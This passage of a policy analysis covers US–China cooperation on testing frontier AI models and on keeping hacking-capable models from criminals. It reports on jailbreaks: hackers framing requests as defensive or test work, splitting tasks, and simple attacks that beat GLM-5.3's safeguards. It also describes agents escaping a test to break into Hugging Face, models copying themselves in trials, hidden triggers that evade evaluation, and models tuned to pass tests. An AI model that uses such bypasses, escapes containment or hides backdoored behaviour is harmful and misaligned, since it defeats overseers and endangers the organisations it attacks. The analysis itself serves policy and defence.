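Beijing has made no widely reported official reply to these evaluations, but some Chinese commentators distrust American safety assessments in general. The CNAS report had urged the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release. The magazine *Wenhua Zongheng*, in its introduction to the translation, called the report's "security threats" a way of lobbying for the suppression of China. The magazine was criticizing a think tank, not CAISI's tests,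 but an office that publishes unflattering rankings of Chinese products will struggle to look neutral in Beijing.

### The Chinese testers

The Chinese body closest to CAISI in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main role is to represent them jointly abroad. The member institutions do the testing.

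The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is responsible for the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's second version, released in September 2025, listed loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks, but it didn't provide tasks for testing models for these risks.

TC260's standard for chatbots is much more concrete. The 2024 version requires a provider to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also keep a separate set of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must also file a security assessment with the internet regulator. This duty applies to services for the Chinese public, so it does not clearly cover a company that only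 uploads an open-weight model for others to run.

China requires a check on a chatbot's answers, while the United States has a voluntary check on a model's abilities. The two can give opposite results. A model that refuses to discuss explosives passes the Chinese test even if it could design them with its refusals removed. A model that repeats a banned political slogan fails the Chinese test, but the slogan would not matter in an American test of weapons-related abilities.

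Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, have come closest to the American approach. In July 2025 they published a framework under which a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger precautions, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, self-replication and deception. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that models had crossed it for biology and chemistry. These results are too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026, but staff at CAISI would recognise the method.

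### What each side could share

The table sorts the material by how much it would reveal.

| Shared item | What the other side gains | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | It knows what a term such as "red line" means in the other country's documents | Almost nothing |
| Test procedures | It can run comparable tests and improve its own | Little, unless they include ways to raise a model's performance |
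| Results | It learns which abilities to prepare for | A model's strengths and weak points, and which company is ahead |
| Test questions | It can repeat the test exactly | Any dangerous knowledge in them, and the test's value once developers train on them |
| Model access | It can check the developer's claims itself | Unreleased abilities, gaps in the safeguards, and answers it could use to train its own model |

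Experts have already done much of the work on vocabulary. By June 2026, the unofficial talks between Tsinghua and Brookings had reached 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun wants the two countries to next agree on a common way of sorting risks into levels, which other countries could also accept. Officials could adopt parts of this work without disclosing anything, but they would still not know whether the other country's models were safe.

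Two papers from 2025 help with the harder rows. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers of working with a rival. The work might push the most advanced AI forward everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. They asked how far each danger applied to four kinds of safety research:

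- **Verification**: ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it.
- **Protocols**: written procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident.
- **Infrastructure**: shared computers and software for safety research.
- **Evaluations**: methods for measuring what a model can do.

Some researchers judged verification methods and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, so sharing it reveals little. An evaluation can include elicitation techniques, which also improve a model in ordinary use. The researchers cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. Someone who wants to build a dangerous ability can also use a measure of that ability as a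 target.

This ranking rests on argument and historical examples. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how much information leaks from a joint test, and the paper does not consider how useful each kind of cooperation would be. That omission matters for protocols, because neither side will learn much from one that contains only common knowledge. Such a protocol could still make their results comparable, for instance by fixing the number of attempts.

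In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries in government and company documents. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or the form of governance each discussed, then rated the agreement between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

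Agreement was strong on making AI reliable and on telling users how a system works, moderate on dangerous abilities, model evaluations and attempts to break a model's safeguards, and weak on disclosing information. Both countries wanted tests before release, but Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. The question in American documents was how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online.

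One proposal is for the two governments to discuss tests for abilities relevant to national security, and for standards bodies such as ISO to handle the reliability of commercial products. This division makes sense because Chinese and American car companies can compare how often their voice assistants fail without involving either country's security services.

The evidence is dated because the American material relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The researchers also settled disagreements over the ratings by discussion and did not calculate how consistently different readers would sort the same passages. They acknowledge that agreement on paper would not guarantee useful talks.

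Siddiqui worked on both papers. One recommends official talks on evaluating dangerous abilities, and the other finds evaluations risky to share. Officials can act on both by agreeing on which abilities to test and what result should cause alarm, while each country keeps its test tasks to itself.

### A cyber test that would teach hacking

Suppose American testers want to know whether a model can take over a power company's control system without human help. They build a 20-computer copy of such a system and leave security flaws in it. They hide a code on the machine that controls the circuit breakers, and the model passes if it returns the code.

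The full test package contains a list of the flaws, a worked solution proving the task is possible, and the software the model uses to enter commands. Together, these would teach a reader how to attack power companies. The copied network would also show a Chinese reader what equipment American companies use, and the software might immediately make a Chinese model better at hacking. China's military hackers may already know most of this, but a criminal who stole the package from either government might not. And once a developer trained a model on the tasks, testers could no longer learn anything from a high score.

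The two sides could exchange a two-page specification instead. It would state the number of computers in each network, the general types of flaw, and the test conditions, under which the model would get a command line and ten attempts of up to eight hours each. Each country would then build its own secret networks to that specification.

The two sides would still need to know whether their versions of the test were equally hard. Each could run its own version on the same open-weight model, which both can download. If the model solved 12 of 40 American tasks and 13 of 40 Chinese ones, the tests would be roughly comparable. If it solved 12 and 30, the testers could discuss the gap without either side having seen the other's tasks. The check works only with a model of middling ability, because one that solved every task or none would score the same on both tests even if one test were harder.

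The specification should also cover how to isolate the test, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from such a test. A page on how to cut internet access, monitor the agents and shut them down would reveal almost nothing about a model. Isolating the test would also protect the other country, since an escaped agent could end up on its computers. This practice probably offers the most safety for the least risk of any that Bessent's officials could exchange.

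A more ambitious method would let one side run secret questions on the other's secret model inside a sealed computing environment, so that neither saw the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of work. But both governments would have to trust the hardware. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a Fudan University centre, says that the conditions on American chip sales have increased Chinese worries about tampering and hidden access. Those worries would extend to an American-made sealed computer, and Americans would be unlikely to trust one made in China.

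### Red lines and joint tests so far

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed more readily than their governments on what to test for. They meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). No leading company is known to have adopted that figure.

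In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to do any of the following:

- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- Take actions that unduly increase its own power.
- Substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction.
- Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

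These statements are not binding, and neither government has turned the list into a rule. But they gave researchers something to measure. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that a Meta model had made working copies of itself in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model in 90%. The team had given the models suitable tools and told them to copy themselves, on a computer with no defences, so the result doesn't show that a model could spread across the internet. It does show that a red line needs a test procedure, because a model that crosses the line in one set-up may not cross it in a more realistic one.

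The line on cyberattacks has the same problem. The agents in the Hugging Face attack chose and entered a target by themselves, but people could disagree about whether the harm was "serious" because the scientists did not define the word. A company that wanted to release such a model would have a strong incentive to argue that the harm it could cause was not serious.

Official joint testing has gone furthest between allies. American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and published their findings. In one test, the Americans used 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tested. Using public challenges avoids the leak described above, but a model may have seen the answers in training. The United States and Britain had also shared intelligence for decades, so their success is weak evidence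 of what Washington and Beijing could manage.

In November 2024, a wider network of safety institutes ran a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, using software from Britain and Singapore. Its members tested general knowledge and performance in several languages, which made it easy to share the work. China does not belong to the network. Both China and the United States signed the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit, which acknowledged dangers from the most advanced models, but China did not join the governments' statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, signed the safety commitments for developers there, and 17 companies later signed a separate Chinese set.

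These precedents suggest starting with an open-weight model and an ordinary subject. Testers could learn where their procedures differ before they tested models on hacking or biology. The results would be dull, which might help the exchange continue when other parts of the relationship deteriorate.

### Whose practices, and what a pass would mean

Bessent's words have made Chinese experts wary. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported that in May he said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the protocol he hoped to agree and "roll those out to the world". The Fudan researchers took this as an attempt to set global norms. Their colleague Cai Cuihong supports a mutual exchange of evaluation methods but wrote that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI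 dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In November Bessent spoke of an "exchange", which is closer to what she asked for. American officials could show they meant it by adopting a Chinese method, such as the two-level warning system from Shanghai.

Some Americans doubt that tests of Chinese models can be trusted. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is possible because a developer can train a model to behave well until a particular word or date appears, and testers who don't know the trigger will probably not find it. The committee has a reason to stress the danger, since it wants American companies to rely less on Chinese models, and an American model could be trained the same way. Even so, exchanging test procedures would not rule out hidden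 triggers.

Critics can also object that shared testing would help China catch up, and they are right about elicitation software and detailed results, which show engineers what to fix. The objection is much weaker for a list of abilities to test or a rule on how many attempts to allow, since American companies already publish a good deal about their testing. China would face a similar risk if it shared the methods its companies use to get strong performance from limited computing power.

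The worry that shared tests could give false reassurance is harder to answer. If a company announced that its model had passed a test agreed by the United States and China, customers might take that as proof of safety. The two governments would also be tempted to set thresholds that all their leading models already met, because neither wants its own models to fail. And a developer that knows the test procedure can prepare a model to pass without making it safer.

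Officials could limit the damage by keeping the tasks secret, changing them regularly and saying publicly that a pass is not permission to release. They could also ask companies to publish the test conditions with each score, including the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A buyer could then see whether a low score, such as 10%, came from one attempt per task or ten.

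## Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists

When Bessent first described the new talks, he gave them a single purpose. He told CNBC on 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, that the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

Specialists often call keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists the easiest interest for the two countries to share. A limit on military AI requires an army to give something up, but neither army needs criminals to have good hacking tools. Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a gang that learns to break into it can attack targets in either country. Both governments accepted a similar principle in 2004, when they voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every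 state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

Several of China's best AI companies publish their models for anyone to download, which makes the models harder to control than plutonium, which a state can lock up and no company gives away. Keeping a powerful model from criminals may therefore mean telling a law-abiding company not to release its product.

### Claude Mythos Preview

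Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and called it the first model that could by itself build sophisticated exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into systems. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally strong tool. The organisations found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Anthropic published. Government officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets, AsiaOne reported, and Bessent's department worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their systems.

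The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed Mythos Preview independently. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden code. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, and no model had solved any at that level before April 2025. In the second, a model attacks a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

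In May, AISI reported 6 takeovers in 10 attempts. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, after failing to do so in April, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

Mythos Preview started with access to the simulated networks, which had no defenders, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence of what it could do to a small, poorly protected company, but weak evidence of what it could do to a large bank.

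Other American companies soon caught up. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the same network in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models on public sale had done so by July. The testers had turned off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot, so the companies had not simply given everyone this ability.

### Four to seven months

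In July AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The American testing centre also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February (CAISI, 2026).

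If Chinese developers caught up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they had with earlier models, they would match it four to seven months after 7 April, between 7 August and 7 November 2026. AISI warned against relying on this assumption, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
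| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 14 May | Bessent says the talks will keep such models from non-state actors | 5 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 10 |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's parameters | 16 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back its parameters | 18 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the parameters | 20 |
| 20 September | He Lifeng and Bessent meet in New York | 24 |
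| 7 November | The seven-month mark | 31 |

Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the best American models. In the joint British and American test, it took over the simulated network once in ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models used about 20 of these flaws to run their own commands on the target, the most serious outcome, but Kimi K3 never did.

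A success rate of one in ten could still be useful to criminals, because they rarely need to break into one particular company. A gang with a foothold in 200 networks as weak as the simulated one could expect to take over about 20.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own figures, which compare it with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model open only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.ai announced them.

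Later tests by outsiders partly supported the claim. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the model through 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three and refused none. So an open-weight model with the same kind of abilities as Mythos Preview appeared about 20 weeks after it, near the early end of the estimate. The tests don't show whether GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview over a whole attack.

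Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during further training of the same base model as GLM-5.2. This complicates control, because a government watching for entirely new models could miss a large gain in an existing one.

### What an agreement would have needed

To keep this level of ability from criminals, the two governments would have had to act before the end of August, about 15 weeks after Bessent's interview. They would have needed to settle at least four points:

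- Which test result makes a model too dangerous to publish without restrictions.
- Who runs the test, and whether they switch the safeguards off.
- How long a developer must then hold the parameters back, and who may use the model in the meantime.
- What American companies would do in return, such as guarding their own parameters against theft and helping Chinese banks and utilities to repair weaknesses.

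If the talks had started when Bessent hoped, they would have begun only seven to eleven weeks before GLM-5.3 was released for anyone to download. The New York meeting took place about three weeks after the release. An agreement reached there might still have covered the next model, but no one could have recalled GLM-5.3.

Z.ai withheld its new model's parameters for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's concern about the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This gives the two governments a precedent for delaying a release, but two weeks is short, since some large organisations take longer than that to install a fix that has already been written.

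### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

Leading American models are mostly closed, while leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight. A joint rule against publishing the parameters of dangerous models would therefore force Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek to change how they do business. It would require few changes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already make organisations register to use their strongest hacking models.

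The main American argument for limits is that nobody can withdraw a model's parameters once they are published. AISI, which also sees real benefits in open models, adds that developers cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. But the joint test found much the same weakness in Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

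Z.ai argues for openness because small security teams and the volunteers who maintain free software also need strong tools and shouldn't depend on a few closed providers. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and, CNA reported, to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Critics replied that a developer cannot enforce such a restriction on a copy of a model that someone else runs and alters. Chinese scholars worry more broadly about how far limits on open models would extend. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports cooperation against cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud, warned in May that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a threat, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

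Price matters to both arguments. AISI estimated that one long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. These prices also let a small hospital with no security budget search its own software for flaws.

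Events since GLM-5.3's release have not settled the dispute. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who favours open models, wrote a few weeks later that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine", because GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold without much visible harm. Then came a month that security specialists named Black October. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He also described how the research organisation Epoch AI, in an experiment, used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser, though an attacker would still have had to lure people to the site.

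The October events are poor evidence against open-weight models in particular. The most alarming was the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) reports that the researchers who found a way to exploit PHP had used new models, including one from Google and one from OpenAI. The same article describes hackers who attacked 400 financial institutions across Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The hackers got past some safeguards by telling the models that they were working in a harmless test environment. A ban on publishing parameters would still have left the hackers with models from two of these three companies.

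A fairer rule would depend on what a model can do for an unvetted user, however the company distributes it. An American company whose safeguards fail a joint test would have to restrict access, just as a Chinese company would have to delay releasing its model's parameters. The burden would still be heavier in China, because good safeguards can get a closed model through the test but probably not an open-weight one. Washington could offset some of this burden by giving Chinese defenders early warning of flaws that American models find in software both countries use.

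### What the biological evidence shows

The cyber results can't be applied to biology, as AISI notes about its own estimate. Software attacks happen entirely on computers, but making a biological virus also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

The best test of whether AI supplies the missing skill is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but chance might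 explain the difference.

The trial shows that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the number who finished from five to ten, a trial of this size would not have shown convincingly that AI was the reason. The trial also did not cover trained biologists or the stronger models of 2026.

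Developers report a model's test results in a system card when they release it. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as "High" risk in biology, the company's level for models that could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat. Anthropic warned in its June card for Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

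These cards can cover a model before release and with its safeguards off, conditions that outsiders seldom get to test. But each company is judging its own product, mainly from questions, simulated tasks and expert opinion. No company has shown in a laboratory whether a beginner with a 2026 model can make a pathogen. The cards also don't describe what someone could do with a Chinese open-weight model after removing its refusals.

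Real cases are rarer still. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* mentions an Anthropic report about a scientist who used Claude to plan research on mutations that could make bird flu more transmissible. The case is a serious warning about people who already have training and a laboratory, but it is not evidence that an untrained terrorist could do the same. Carrying out an experiment also takes much more than planning it.

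### Where "non-state" breaks down

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers had told the model that it was doing defensive work for a security firm, and had split the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, though some of the passwords it reported finding did not work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but published little technical evidence that others could use to check this. Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said that China opposes hacking.

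If Anthropic was right, a promise to keep models from non-state actors would not have covered the campaign. The term "non-state actor" also fits hackers for hire poorly. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with breaking into email accounts for Chinese security agencies, and alleged that the company sometimes hacked first and then looked for a government buyer.

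| Case | Who was behind it | Which models they used |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic; China denies it | Claude |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | A 26-year-old suspect | A Chinese open-source tool and Claude Code |
| 400 Latin American financial institutions, 2026 | Unnamed hackers | Models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot |
| French commercial refrigerators, October 2026 | An Iranian military unit, according to France; Iran denies it | Unconfirmed; a Chinese model, according to Bessent |

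The refrigerator attack became a dispute between Washington and Beijing, although neither country was the victim. Hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators at about 700 French sites, mostly supermarkets, and at least 15 fires broke out. On 9 November French officials blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that worked through groups posing as vigilante hackers, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reported that Iran called the accusation baseless.

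Three days later, Bessent told an audience at the Heritage Foundation, "That was a Chinese model." He offered no public evidence, according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. He may have had intelligence that he could not share. But the company behind many of the refrigerators said that several were obsolete or ran outdated software, and security experts thought the attack had been easy, so the hackers may not have needed AI. They could have used it cheaply, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* describes an experiment in which researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to help build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6.

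Hu Qimu, a scholar at Huaqiao University, replied in Global Times that investigators should rely on technical evidence and that Washington wanted a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI. China's Ministry of State Security had already used the French attack on 28 October to warn Chinese companies about weak passwords and exposed equipment. Both governments thus saw the same danger, but Bessent's remark started a quarrel about whose software was to blame.

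Chinese officials gave a similar answer in September, when American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models. The Foreign Ministry told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for more cooperation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

On 20 November Bessent extended the charge to every AI-based attack, but the attackers in the Latin American and South Korean cases also used American models. He called keeping American laboratories ahead the best defence, according to the fuller account in Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. In May he had offered a joint protocol as the way to keep models from non-state actors. Keeping American laboratories ahead requires no cooperation from China, and it doesn't protect Chinese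 or French companies that those laboratories won't supply.

### Practical measures

The two governments could work against criminals without first settling the dispute over open-weight models. Some measures apply after an attacker has obtained a model, so they help regardless of which country the model came from.

| Measure | US–China precedent |
|---|---|
| Customer checks | Yes, in banking; none between the governments for AI |
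| Screening of DNA orders | Yes, between companies; no public government agreement |
| Warnings about criminal groups | Partly, in the 2015 cyber agreement and the new incident channel |
| Joint law enforcement | Yes, against drug traffickers |

International standards against money laundering require banks in both countries to identify their customers. In April 2024 the US Treasury and China's central bank agreed to exchange experience on the subject, so Bessent's department has an example to follow. An AI company could ask for proof of identity before unlocking advanced hacking functions, as Z.ai promised to do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid this check, but may still have to rent powerful chips from a cloud company, which could ask for the same proof.

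Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and ask who the buyer is. Members of an international industry group founded in 2009, including companies from the US and China, do this voluntarily. A terrorist who designs a sequence with an open-weight model still has to obtain the DNA, so this screening works even after the model's safeguards have failed. Buyers can avoid it by using a supplier that does not take part, but a legal requirement in both countries would leave fewer such suppliers.

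Shared warnings are further from being routine. In 2015 the two governments promised to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity. According to ChinaTechNews, the new channel is for serious incidents, but neither government has explained whether that includes an attack that a criminal group is still preparing. A warning about such a group could list the servers and stolen accounts it is using, which police need far more than the name of the model.

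American and Chinese police have already cooperated on a case that ended in convictions. In November 2019, a court in the Chinese city of Xingtai sentenced nine people for trafficking fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, to the United States, after American investigators passed information to their Chinese counterparts. China suspended such cooperation in August 2022, and the two governments set up a new counternarcotics group in January 2024.

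A similar case against AI-assisted hackers would be harder to build. The two countries have no extradition treaty, so each would have to prosecute the suspects it found at home. If the hackers had used Claude, Chinese prosecutors would need an American company's records of the hackers' prompts. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the only records might be there, and police would have to seize the computers before the suspects erased the evidence.

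## China's demand for an equal mechanism

Police in the two countries would need each other's help to build such a case, and neither government can order the other to give it. Chinese officials want the whole dialogue to work the same way, as a mechanism between equals that Washington would not use to contain China. The officials describe this as "respect, fairness and reciprocity", while the explicit contrast with containment comes mostly from Chinese scholars and commentators.

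### What Beijing asks for

Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the three words to reporters on 26 September, the day after Xi's state visit ended, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said respect applied to the other country's sovereignty, territory, political system and "core interests". Fairness meant settling differences through consultation and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Reciprocity meant that neither country stands above the other and that each side's concerns get equal attention.

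Wang was describing the whole relationship, including Taiwan and trade. Two days later Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, applied the same principles to the AI dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Wang also reported that the two presidents thought their countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", but the AI passage in the White House fact sheet contains nothing similar.

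Washington uses two of the three words, "fairness" and "reciprocity", in its own way. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House endorsed a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The Heritage Foundation reads that phrase to mean that the United States will support the relationship only as long as it serves American interests. In Trump's trade policy, "reciprocal" has usually meant charging other countries the tariffs they charge. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that the Americans emphasised deals, while the Chinese emphasised status and rules of conduct. Both governments can therefore endorse reciprocity without agreeing on what it means.

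Chinese scholars are more direct about containment. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that Washington should stop viewing every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment or ideological competition". Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, goes much further, telling Asia Times (2026) that the United States wants rules that keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, while China only seeks a fairer voice. Before the September talks he predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", a harsh but fairly accurate description of the result. However, Chen speaks only for himself, and Wang's official wording leaves much more room for a deal.

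### The grievances of 2026

In June, foreign nationals lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The Trump administration had pressed for the shutdown after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Few Chinese companies probably lost legitimate accounts, because Anthropic did not offer its services in China and had barred majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. But the suspension was in line with a fear that Lizzi Lee had described in May, that China would be denied strong American cyber tools. Wang's remark about guarding against each other is consistent with that fear, though Xinhua's account of his briefing does not mention the models.

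A rule based on nationality is a crude way to stop hackers because it also shuts out a French bank's security team. That breadth also makes the June suspension weaker evidence of a plan to contain China than a measure aimed only at Chinese users would be.

The dispute over distillation began earlier in the year and is harder to judge. A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In April the White House's science and technology office alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy leading American models this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The office did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the campaigns. In July Bessent said the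 administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. American agencies also made accusations in September, which Beijing rejected as smears.

Outsiders can't easily check either side's account. The American companies hold the records of who asked their models what, and they have commercial reasons to complain. A cheap and capable Chinese model proves little by itself, because Chinese developers have other ways to save computing power. Asia Times mentions two: "mixture of experts", which activates only the relevant part of a model for each question, and "sparse attention", which focuses computation on the important parts of a long text.

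Distillation is also partly a safety matter. A company can copy a model's abilities without copying its refusals, and the White House office complained that the safeguards are lost. American officials could raise distillation as a safety risk in the AI dialogue, and Chinese officials could answer that Washington was using a safety forum to protect its companies' profits.

The third grievance, over chips, became the most serious, although the year began with a US concession. On 13 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, said it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). On 31 May, according to Tolomia (2026), BIS reminded companies that they also needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned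 firms outside China, a rule it said had applied since 2023.

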